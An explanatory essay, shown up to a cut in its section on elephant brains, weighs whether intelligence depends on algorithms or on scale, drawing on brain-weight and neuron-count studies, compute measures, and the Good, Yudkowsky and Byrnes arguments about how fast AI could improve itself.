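# Is intelligence a matter of algorithm or of scale? The brain-size argument for fast AI progress

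## What the question asks, and the facts about brains it starts from

The brain-size argument is about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) could improve. It starts from the observation that a brilliant person's brain is made of the same tissue as anyone else's and is hardly larger, yet achieves far more. Some writers infer that intelligence depends mainly on a brain's configuration (how it is organised) and much less on its scale (how much material it contains). If machines are similar, an AI that could rewrite its own methods might become much more capable on the hardware it already had, and could then use that added capability to find further improvements. Critics dispute the step from people to machines, and some also dispute the step from brain size to configuration.

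### Two brains in Göttingen

The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss and the pathologist and physician Conrad Heinrich Fuchs, both of the University of Göttingen, died in that city in 1855. Rudolf Wagner, an anatomist at the university and a friend of Gauss, examined both brains. Gauss's weighed 1,492 grams and Fuchs's 1,499. Wagner (1860), in *Vorstudien zu einer wissenschaftlichen Morphologie und Physiologie des menschlichen Gehirns als Seelenorgan*, ranked 964 brains from heaviest to lightest. Fuchs's was 111th and Gauss's 125th. The brains of other eminent men ranked far apart. The naturalist Georges Cuvier's was third, at 1,861 grams, and the Göttingen professor Hausmann's was 641st, at 1,226. Wagner concluded that gifted people have well-developed brains, but that these brains do not differ strikingly in total weight from those of other normal people.

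He also separated the cerebral hemispheres, where he believed thinking took place, from the cerebellum and brainstem, and compared the weights of the two portions. The hemispheres weighed 6.70 times as much as the rest in five scholars and 6.71 times as much in five manual workers.

At some point after Wagner's examinations, somebody put the brains of Gauss and Fuchs in each other's jars, and nobody noticed until 2013. *Unravelling the true identity of the brain of Carl Friedrich Gauss* (Max Planck Society, 2013) reports that the neuroscientist Renate Schweizer was looking at scans of what everyone took for Gauss's brain when she saw a rare bridge of tissue across the central sulcus, the groove between the areas for movement and touch. Wagner's old pictures showed that bridge in Fuchs's brain. The bridge had nothing to do with talent. *Revisiting a historic human brain with magnetic resonance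 imaging* (Schweizer, Helms and Frahm, 2014) reports that it occurs in about 0.6 per cent of brains and generally causes no neurological symptoms. A neuropathologist who looked at the new scans judged both brains largely unremarkable.

The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Nobody had compared the two brains in the intervening years, so nobody had much chance to notice. Fuchs was a distinguished professor, so the comparison is between a genius and a very able man. Most of the other brains on Wagner's list came from sick people. Gauss also died at 77, and Fuchs in his early fifties. Brains shrink in old age, and some of the studies reviewed in *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) found a loss of roughly half a per cent a year from about age 60. At that rate, Gauss's brain would have weighed a little over 1,600 grams when he was Fuchs's age, well above the average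 of 1,400.

Albert Einstein is a clearer example, though he too died old, at 76. *Different brain structures associated with artistic and scientific creativity* summarises work by Anderson and Harvey, who found that his brain weighed less than the average man's. Such cases support only the modest claim that great ability does not require an unusually large brain. Only measurements of many people can settle whether larger brains go with somewhat higher ability on average.

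### Three things that "configuration" can mean

If brain size does not explain a difference in intelligence between two people, a better algorithm is only one possible explanation. "Configuration" covers at least three different things, which people in this debate often conflate.

An algorithm is the procedure a system follows to learn and think, including its built-in architecture and its rules for learning. Imagine two identical computers, each putting a million names in alphabetical order. One compares every name with every other name, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. The other repeatedly splits the list in half, sorts the small pieces and merges them, which takes about 20 million. Both produce the same list, but the second procedure needs about 25,000 times fewer comparisons.

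Learned content is the knowledge and skill that a system has acquired, as distinct from the procedure that acquired it. A neural network, for example, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. If engineers train one copy of a network on chess games and another on X-ray images, both copies have the same architecture, learning rule and number of parameters, but only the first can play chess. Gauss and Fuchs differed at least in learned content, since Gauss had spent decades on mathematics and Fuchs on medicine.

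Build quality is how well a shared design is carried out in one individual. A chip factory prints many copies of one processor. Even when the design has no faults, tiny irregularities in manufacturing leave some copies with a dead core or unable to run reliably at full speed, and the manufacturer sells those for less as slower models. Brains could vary in the same way if growing one from a shared genetic plan goes better in some people than in others.

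These possibilities have different consequences for AI. Once somebody finds a better algorithm, every machine can run it, and it helps with whatever the machine learns next. Learned content is also easy to copy, but acquiring it first takes data and training. Better build quality would help a machine much less, because removing faults can only bring a system up to the level its design allows, and computers already copy software almost perfectly. If Gauss outdid his colleagues because his brain had fewer faults than theirs, his example is poor evidence that algorithms far better than the human one exist.

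So ruling out size does not show that intelligence is a matter of algorithm. The candidates are also hard to tell apart by observation, because they affect one another. A person who learns slightly faster at six may know vastly more at forty, and someone who meets them at forty sees mostly the knowledge. The ordinary split between hardware and software hides the distinction too, because "software" can cover both the learning procedure and everything it has learned. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), for example, counts trained models as software alongside handwritten programs, which is sensible for its purpose of estimating hardware.

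### The human brain in figures

The debate makes two comparisons, one between people and one between people and chimpanzees, our closest living relatives along with bonobos. Brains of similar size make the first comparison interesting. In the second, size differs a great deal. Pittella's review gives these figures (the cerebral cortex is the brain's folded outer layer):

| | Human | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|
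| Average brain weight | 1,400 g | 390 g |
| Lightest and heaviest | 900–1,720 g (1,130 people) | 308–458 g (42 animals) |
| Share of body weight | 2% | 0.7% |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 10–21 billion, depending on the study | 7.4 billion (one animal) |
| Brain's share of the body's resting energy | 19–24% | 9–13% |

The human brain is usually said to be three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which fits the average weights, since they differ by a factor of 3.6. The ratio is smaller for neurons in the cortex, where people have between 1.4 and 2.8 times as many as the single chimpanzee in the table, depending on which human count one accepts. Sources also disagree slightly on volume. Pittella gives 1,350 cubic centimetres for the space inside a human skull, while *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives that figure for the brain itself and about 1,700 for the space inside the skull.

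The best-known estimate of the number of neurons in the human brain, 86 billion, is good enough as a round figure, but it is based on only four brains. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) counted the neurons in four men's brains and reported an average of 86.1 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that with so small a sample, the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Roberto Lent's group later applied the same method to five elderly women and got an average of about 67 billion, with a plausible range of 61 to 73 billion, so the two ranges meet only at 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the familiar number and stresses how hard it is to study human brains after death, though he too recommends using such estimates cautiously.

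Lent's data also bear on the Göttingen story. The lightest of the five women's brains weighed 1,014 grams and held about 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 grams and held about 63 billion. Five brains are too few to establish a rule, but they show that weight is an unreliable guide to the number of neurons. Pittella also reports that the number of neurons in the cortex varies by a factor of two or more between individuals. Two brains of equal weight may therefore differ considerably in scale, if scale means neurons and the connections between them. Finding that weight does not explain a difference in intelligence therefore does not rule out scale, and ruling out scale would not be enough to show that the algorithm explains it.

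Scientists know the number of connections, or synapses, much less precisely. *Brain Entropy During Aging Through a Free Energy Principle Approach* gives about 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives a range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ and cites estimates as high as 10¹⁵. The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. That figure is the middle of the 15 to 25 watt range in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*.

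### Measuring machines

For AI systems, the nearest counterpart to these figures is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Training usually takes far more compute than use. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

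People in the field often count in orders of magnitude, which suits quantities as uncertain as the brain's computing power. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of a hundred. Training the network takes nine orders of magnitude more computation than using it once. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith found it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a range of four orders of magnitude, would be enough to match what a human brain can do. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would suffice. In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 delivered roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them would have reached his figure on paper. He added that the machine would also need enough memory, fast enough access to it, and the right software, which might be very hard to create.

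Effective compute is a way of putting hardware and algorithms on one scale. It is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, that is, by how much a system gets out of each operation compared with some earlier method:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the operations, efficiency has doubled, and a developer with the same chips has twice the effective compute. A method that needs 10²⁴ FLOP where the old one needed 10²⁵ raises effective compute by one order of magnitude, as much as having ten times as many chips would. This measure lets researchers ask how much of AI's progress came from better methods and how much from more chips. It also treats better code and more chips as interchangeable, which is part of what is being debated.

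### Good's intelligence explosion

All this bears on the speed of AI progress because of an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good called the resulting runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

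Good did not say that the improvement had to come from better algorithms, and two of his remarks point to hardware. In explaining how a machine might better itself, he mentioned its "acquiring new equipment". He also guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. Elsewhere he leaned towards algorithms, or at least towards build quality. He reasoned that because neurons are not fully reliable, the brain must depend partly on redundancy, so a computer with reliable parts might need far fewer operations than the brain performs.

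The source of the improvement matters because code and hardware change at different speeds. A programmer or an AI can alter a program in hours, but a new chip factory takes years to build, and its chips then have to reach a data centre. If every round of self-improvement needs more chips, the speed of the explosion is limited by how fast the construction industry and its suppliers can work. If better code is enough, that delay disappears. Yudkowsky (2013) describes this possibility in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where an AI rewrites its own software without first having to build factories. Testing new code can still be slow, since some ideas need a long training run before anyone knows whether they work.

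There are four competing views on what decides how far and how fast such a process could go. On the configuration view, the way a mind is organised matters much more than its size, so better algorithms alone could take an AI well past human ability. On the scale view, ability depends mostly on the amount of hardware. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, for example, treats the absolute number of neurons as a useful guide to an animal's cognitive complexity. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* disputes this practice for extinct species. On the shared-knowledge view, people outdo apes mainly because they pass on what they learn and build on it over generations, so much of what looks like one person's intelligence belongs to a whole culture. On the physical view, energy and heat set the limit, because every brain and every computer must power its operations and get rid of the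 heat they produce. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing information, called the Landauer limit.

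## The case that configuration matters most

In its popular form the argument takes four steps. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, sets it out in order to reject it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Human brains are nearly identical in design.
2. Their owners nevertheless differ widely in ability.
3. So small changes of design can bring large gains in ability.
4. So an AI that catches up with the least able people will overtake the ablest very soon afterwards.

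Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the same point with a drawing. His essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end, the last two close together. The line continues to the right past Einstein. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ by a few "engine tweaks" at most. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that Einstein should be far to the right.

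Both men had a point, because the line has no units, and two brains can be close in design but far apart in achievement. In the popular argument, premise 1 is about design and premise 2 is about achievement, and the small difference in design is assumed to cause the large difference in achievement. But Grace objects that less able people may have the same design less well built, in which case premise 3 does not follow. Step 4 also has gaps. A small change can be hard to find, just as a programmer can spend a week looking for one wrong character. And an AI that performs as well as a dull person need not have a similar brain, so it need not be a few tweaks away from Einstein.

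Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contains a more careful version of the argument, which relies very little on differences between people. Most of its evidence comes from the hominids, by which he means our ancestors and their relatives since the split from chimpanzees.

### What reinvestment has to achieve

Yudkowsky wants to show that an AI could make large gains on hardware it already has or can quickly rent, simply by doing better computer science, and could keep reinvesting those gains until it was far ahead of people. He ranks the possible investments like this:

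quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Quantity means more minds, size means bigger ones, speed means faster ones and quality means better-designed ones. He ranks quantity last because no number of chimpanzees can do a human being's intellectual work. Similarly, ten small processors with slow links between them can never beat a single processor as powerful as all ten combined, and on many problems they do much worse. So he expects that a researcher with a brain four times as big would usually be worth more than four ordinary researchers, though he admits to "considerable handwaving". He cites computer chess as evidence for quality, since a modern program on a ten-year-old machine beats a ten-year-old program on a modern machine.

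The chess comparison sets algorithms against hardware, but only in one narrow field. The chimpanzee comparison can't separate the two, because human brains are both larger than chimpanzee brains and organised differently. It supports ranking quantity last, but doesn't show whether quality matters more than size. Yudkowsky was arguing mainly with the economist Robin Hanson, who had modelled an economy filled with software copies of human brains and predicted that it would double every few months. Hanson's model allows for more minds but not better ones. He replied that leaving a factor out of a formal model does not mean thinking it negligible.

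Whether any of these investments could feed an explosion depends on what Yudkowsky calls *k*, a term from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. In an AI, it would be the amount of further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. Starting from one unit, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …, which levels off only if *k* is below 1. If *k* is 0.9, the total approaches 10. If *k* is 1.1, each round is bigger than the one before, and the fiftieth round after the first unit adds about 117 times as much as that unit.

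How long each round takes matters as much as *k* itself. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942 with *k* at 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were delayed, released when the products of earlier fissions broke down. Without them *k* would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. If the "prompt" neutrons, which are released immediately, had brought *k* to 1.0006 alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, a new chip factory is like a delayed neutron and a code change is like a prompt one. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1 per cent in an hour. If the AI can keep reinvesting, the hourly gain compounds to more than 6,000-fold over the year.

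Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes. In the "fizzle", *k* is below 1, because most problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step of progress. In the "combustion", *k* is just above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually. In the "explosion", prompt *k* is far above 1. Yudkowsky says that he intends no argument by analogy, and the analogy would be weak support for one. Physicists can count neutrons, but there is no unit of intelligence, and one early reader of Yudkowsky's *New report*, the post announcing the paper, could not tell what units it used for cognitive work. *k* could also start well above 1 and fall below it as the easy improvements run out. Later models of this feedback tend to use the returns to research (*r*), which is easier to measure. It is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort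 doubles once.

### Four times the brain

Yudkowsky argues that *k* could be high by comparing humans with *Australopithecus*, an extinct upright-walking African ape with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. He reasons that if making that brain four times larger had been enough to produce a human, evolution would have done it much sooner, because organ size can change quickly under strong selection. He estimates that it took about five million years. He concludes that most of the difference between the two species comes from better algorithms.

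By his own formula, a mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. With a 3 per cent advantage and a population of half a million, that is about 875 generations, or some 20,000 years. In five million years, about 250 such mutations could spread one after another, and many more could if they spread at the same time.

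That is plenty of time for an organ to grow, but evolution favors a larger brain only when its benefits outweigh the extra food it needs and the added danger at birth. If the extra food became available slowly, brains would have grown slowly even if size was all that mattered. So the time intelligence took to evolve is weak evidence about what changed in the brain.

The anatomy does not help much either. Yudkowsky grants that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and no doubt many small adjustments. Supporters of the scale view say much the same, based on neuron counts. Yudkowsky explains the resemblance by the way complex machinery evolves. If mutation B is useful only in the presence of mutation A, selection cannot favour B until A is common, and if mutation C needs both, selection cannot favour it until both are common. Deep redesign is therefore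 slow even when selection is intense. His explanation makes the resemblance compatible with better algorithms, but it also implies that the new algorithms were adjustments to an old design. A sceptic can then ask why adjustments should get most of the credit when the obvious change was in size.

Five million years of this improvement produced a human brain about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, rather than a hundred times. Yudkowsky takes this to refute the view that equal steps in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware. If that view were right, an AI would soon have to stop improving and wait for new chips.

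The fossil record rules out a hundredfold increase in brain size, but it is consistent with hardware requirements that grow exponentially with intelligence. If ability rises by one fixed step each time a brain doubles in size, hardware requirements are exponential in the sense that Yudkowsky attacks. A fourfold increase is two doublings, so the fossils would look the same, provided that two steps are enough to separate a chimpanzee from a person. Without a scale of intelligence, nobody can say whether two steps is a large or small difference.

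### A mutation that saves energy

Yudkowsky treats the growth of hominid brains as a sign that better wiring had made extra size more worthwhile, whereas people usually treat it as a sign of what size does for intelligence. This is the most original part of the argument, and he presents it in his announcement as new to readers.

An animal has limited energy to divide among its organs. If a little more energy for the brain leads to more descendants than a little more for the immune system, selection will favour animals that put more into the brain, until extra energy would add equally to descendants in either use. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do all its present thinking on 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. Selection might shrink the brain and use the saved energy elsewhere if the animal was already clever enough to hunt deer and would gain nothing from being cleverer. But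 since the same energy now supports more thinking, selection might instead favour giving the brain as much energy as before, or even more.

Yudkowsky allows for a bottleneck too, and illustrates it with hot dogs. Every meal needs one sausage and one bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, but the first sausage takes one unit, the second two, the third three and so on. Nine meals take 54 units, 45 for the sausages and 9 for the buns. If buns took no work, 54 units still wouldn't be enough for a tenth meal, because ten sausages take 55. In the same way, improving one part of the brain achieves little if another part is the limit and scales badly.

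Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of hominid brains that more neurons must still have led to more thinking, and more thinking to more descendants. Economists call this pattern, where using a resource more efficiently increases demand for it, the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal.

A little algebra shows how much follows. Let *E* be the energy the brain uses, *a* the thinking it does per unit of energy, and *W* = *aE* the total amount of thinking. Let *B*(*W*) be the benefit, counted in descendants, and *B*′ the benefit of a little more thinking. The last unit of energy spent on the brain then brings in *a* × *B*′(*aE*). Selection settles where this equals the return on energy elsewhere in the body. The mutation raises *a* by a factor of 20/19, or 5.3 per cent. If the return elsewhere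 stays the same, the outcome depends on how quickly the benefit of thinking tails off:

| Benefit of thinking | Brain's energy use after the mutation (20 before) |
|---|---|
| A fixed need, with no benefit beyond it | 19.0 |
| Tails off fast (*B* = −1/*W*) | 19.5 |
| Logarithmic (*B* = log *W*) | 20.0 |
| Tails off slowly (*B* = √*W*) | 21.1 |

Greater efficiency leads to a larger brain if the returns to thinking diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns do, and to a smaller one if they diminish faster. This makes the Jevons step more than a loose comparison. The fizzle scenario assumes roughly logarithmic returns to thinking, but a brain that grows because it has become more efficient must be getting better returns than that, at least when measured in descendants.

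The word "because" is the weak point. In the same equation, the brain also grows if energy becomes easier to obtain or thinking becomes more valuable, even with *a* unchanged. Cooked food could have made energy easier to obtain, and cleverer rivals could have made thinking more valuable. Growth shows that the benefit of brain tissue rose relative to the burden of supporting it, but not that better algorithms were the reason. Yudkowsky takes that explanation from his earlier argument about *Australopithecus*, which is not strong enough to support it.

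Even if Yudkowsky is right about the cause, we can't infer from a fourfold increase in brain size how much the algorithms improved. Their efficiency had to rise fourfold if the benefit of thinking grows as the square root of the amount of thinking, but 256-fold if it grows as the fifth root. Yudkowsky concedes that the record provides very little quantitative evidence of what larger brains achieve when the algorithms stay the same. He calls size a kind of investment he knows relatively little about.

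He concedes that difficult births might explain why nobody has a triple-sized head, even if such a head would make its owner superintelligent. Yet some people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived the birth, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so recent selection for size cannot have been strong. He also concedes it is plausible that, in very recent evolution, better algorithms have made the brain need less energy without making it bigger. The gains would then have moved from the bottom row of the table to the upper ones.

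He also thinks hardware matters. Better algorithms and extra hardware each make the other more valuable. A $1 million innovation that improves everything a firm does by 1 per cent is well worth buying for a $1 billion company but not for a $10 million one. By the same logic, an AI stuck below *k* = 1 might cross the threshold just because somebody ran it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power.

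In present-day AI, the benefit of better algorithms also depends on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training AI models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the key innovations of those years on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from the same MIT group, attributes most of the past decade's gains to innovations that improve efficiency by a larger factor as compute grows. That fits Yudkowsky's account of how quality and size interact, but it complicates his ranking of quality above size, because an innovation that helps only at large scale can't be credited to quality alone.

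### Whether the gains were getting harder

An AI that followed the same path as the hominids would slow down if each improvement was harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky sees no sign of that in the fossils. Hominid brain size plotted against time gives a line that is straight or bends slightly upwards, and he reads the remains of tools, campfires and throats the same way. He adds that if returns had been diminishing, other species should have been catching up. Instead, humans have pulled far ahead in intelligence, which no species has done in poison, though millions are poisonous.

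He admits that time is a poor measure of how much selection acted on the brain. The more hominids lived by their wits, the more selection would have acted on their brains and the less on everything else, so steady progress per million years could hide shrinking progress per unit of selection. He answers that a mutation with advantage *s* has only a 2*s* chance of spreading through the population, or 6 per cent for an advantage of 3 per cent. If the advantages of brain mutations had become tiny, brain evolution would nearly have stopped.

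This sets a minimum for the reproductive gain from each successful mutation, but not for the gain in intelligence. If everybody wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny advantage in intelligence can lead to many more offspring. Yudkowsky mentions this kind of runaway sexual selection and agrees that it would weaken the inference. The point about other species is also weaker than it sounds. Hominids did have close competitors, including the Neanderthals, and our lead looks enormous partly because those competitors are extinct.

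The fossil record also ends with humans, so it cannot show what happens beyond the human level. Yudkowsky replies that he knows of no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply at that point, and he sees plenty of room for improvement in a brain that, in most people, cannot multiply two three-digit numbers unaided. However, there is an obvious reason to expect an AI that learns by imitating human writing to have trouble near the human level, since the writing contains only what people already know. No slowdown has appeared so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Those models combine a new training method with more computing per answer, so the finding supports continuing returns but does not show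 that configuration produced them.

### From evolution to engineering

If the last stretch of the road was easy for evolution, Yudkowsky thinks it is unlikely to be hard for engineers, because they can plan and natural selection cannot. His example is the freely rotating wheel. Cells have one in ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes their fuel, but wheels are almost unknown elsewhere in biology because the intermediate forms are so hard to come by. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and work towards it. Yudkowsky therefore expects engineers to find each part of the road easier than evolution did, despite evolution's very long head start.

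He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, and another ninety to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. People and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture, so he thinks human intelligence is a small addition to a chimpanzee's, and anyone who can build the equivalent of a chimpanzee should be able to add the rest.

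AI has not followed the evolutionary route this reasoning assumes. Chess programs overtook the world champion without first passing through an ape-like stage, and Yudkowsky himself notes that their methods do not carry over to other human abilities. If engineers can reach human performance in one field after another by other routes, then the short evolutionary distance from ape to human is weak evidence of how long the remaining fields will take.

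Evolution's success may also mislead us because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe it. It may have taken extraordinary luck, and we would see the same success either way. To address this, Yudkowsky draws on work by Hanson and by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, and imagines a group of lockpickers. Each has five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes longer than five hours on average. A few lucky people open all five. Among them, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours will have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten, because anyone who needed long for either lock ran out of time.

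By the same logic, the improbable steps in the history of life should be spread roughly evenly over the history of the Earth, hundreds of millions of years apart, however improbable each one was. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and us are too short to be a plausible gap between such steps, and the fifty million or so since our mouse-like ancestors probably are too. So the selection effect could hide a very improbable step before those ancestors, but probably not after them. This shows that the stretch of history Yudkowsky relies on was not a fluke for a process that already had a working ape brain to modify, but AI engineers do not have such a brain to start from.

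### Byrnes and the undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has revived the case in a form that does not depend on AI improving itself. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has found, and that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, do not have it. He thinks their makers compensate with enormous amounts of computing and research.

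His evidence that the core exists is the human cortex. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units of six or so layers each, which starts out random and learns nearly everything. The instructions for growing the whole brain fit in a rather small genome. With that one design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces this view to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture. It contrasts this with evolved modularity, the view that the brain is a messy collection of specialised mechanisms, only a few of which do any general learning. If the modular view is right, there may be no simple core to find.

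Byrnes guesses that once somebody has the right algorithm, a human-level AI will run on something like one gaming graphics card and need a thousand times less computing for training than LLMs took in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so he means roughly 2 × 10²². After the new kind of AI first does something impressive, he thinks it would take 0 to 30 person-years to bring it to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out far better and faster than people in essentially every field. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast built around LLMs, allows millions of person-years for the same gap.

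Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky on this point. He argues that an AI good enough at AI research to redesign itself would already have an ability that carries over to every other field, and the decisive change would already have happened. Self-improvement would only shorten a transition that he expects to take two years at most.

The main reply, from a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, is that a weak version of the new algorithm would come first, and somebody would run it on a huge cluster of chips, perhaps in combination with an LLM. The commenter expects a far larger machine to be doing big parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card could produce a superintelligence. A simple core can also take a long time to develop. An explanation of the core of a modern LLM would fit in thirty pages, but getting there took many years. Programs also took years to climb through the human range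 in chess and Go. The commenter estimates from the training record of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, that getting from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing.

Byrnes answers that something would have to hold progress back at each stage, and he cannot see what would. Once researchers understand the brain in outline, they will have some 100,000 neuroscience papers to help with the details. He also expects early versions to go unnoticed, because they will do nothing that LLMs cannot already do. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) attributes the long run of small improvements that people see in LLMs, so far as it is real, to LLMs' dependence on data and computing. He does not expect brain-like AI to share that dependence.

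The disagreement is about whether half of the right algorithm is useful. Evolution built the brain in small steps, and most of them must have helped when they appeared, which suggests that partial versions work. But people copying a finished machine may assemble it in a different order, and their partial copy may not work, just as a steam engine does not run without a vital part. Historical evidence supports the commenter. Byrnes concedes that sudden leaps are rare in technologies with large profits at stake, and his exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin.

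He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproven when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize for a proof. His point is that a valuable answer can go undiscovered for a long time, no matter how many people want it.

Byrnes's argument also supports Yudkowsky's less than it seems to. Byrnes finds the brain's algorithm far better than that of today's AI, but he says that not much evolution happened between apes and people. If chimpanzees have the same uniform cortex running the same algorithm, we may differ from them mostly in having more cortex. Byrnes's list of ways an AI could surpass the human brain begins with more neurons.

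## The case that scale matters most

On the scale view, people are cleverer than chimpanzees mainly because they have more cortex. The biological evidence is mostly neuron counts by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators. The evidence from AI is that simple learning programs became more capable as their makers gave them more compute.

### How to count billions of neurons

The traditional way to count neurons is to slice a brain, count the cells in small samples under a microscope and extrapolate to the whole brain. This requires representative samples, which are hard to choose because neurons are much denser in some parts of a brain than in others. Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent avoided this problem by dissolving the tissue before counting.

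*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes how to count the neurons in a brain. The researchers cut the brain into blocks, weigh each block and grind it up in detergent. The detergent breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. A brain cell normally has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei gives the number of cells. A dye that binds to DNA makes the nuclei glow. The researchers shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, count them in four tiny samples and scale up to the whole volume. If 100 nanolitres contain 150 nuclei, 20 millilitres contain 30 million. An antibody that attaches to the nuclei of neurons then shows what fraction of the cells were neurons. If a fifth were, the block held 6 million neurons.

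Grinding also destroys every connection in the brain, so the method measures one kind of scale and gives no information about wiring.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, brought together such counts for 41 species, 15 of them primates. They found that the weight of the cortex rises with its number of neurons, *N*, in two different ways:

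- in primates, weight is proportional to *N*^1.09
- in the other mammals, weight is proportional to *N*^1.69

In most mammals, neurons get bigger as the cortex gains more of them, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons is about 49 times as heavy. Primate neurons hardly grow, so a primate cortex with ten times as many neurons is only 12 times as heavy. An elephant's cortex follows the non-primate rule and would have to weigh about 17 kilograms to hold as many neurons as a human cortex, which weighs 1.2 kilograms.

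People fit the primate rule. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reviews this work and describes the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain in number of neurons. Our cortex has about 16 billion neurons, twice as many as a gorilla's or an orangutan's. On this account, tightly packed neurons give primates an advantage over other mammals, and people have an advantage over other primates because their brains are the largest.

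However, "scaled-up" describes only the numbers. Two brains with quite different wiring could lie on the same line, because the method destroys the wiring before the counting starts. The line also does not show how the numbers relate to intelligence. Showing that requires comparing the abilities of different species, and species differ in so many ways that such comparisons are hard to interpret.

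An experiment on guppies comes closer to changing size alone. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, studied female fish from lines bred for larger or smaller brains. The lines differed by more than 15 per cent in relative brain weight, and the larger brains had correspondingly more neurons. Earlier experiments had found cognitive differences between the lines. These results support the scale view, although breeding for brain size may have altered other traits too.

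### Elephants and whales

Some animals have much bigger brains than we do, which is an obvious objection to the scale view. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) dissolved the brain of one adult male African elephant to count its neurons. The brain weighed 4.6 kilograms and had 257 billion neurons, both about three times the human figures. But 97.5 per cent of the neurons were in the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many.

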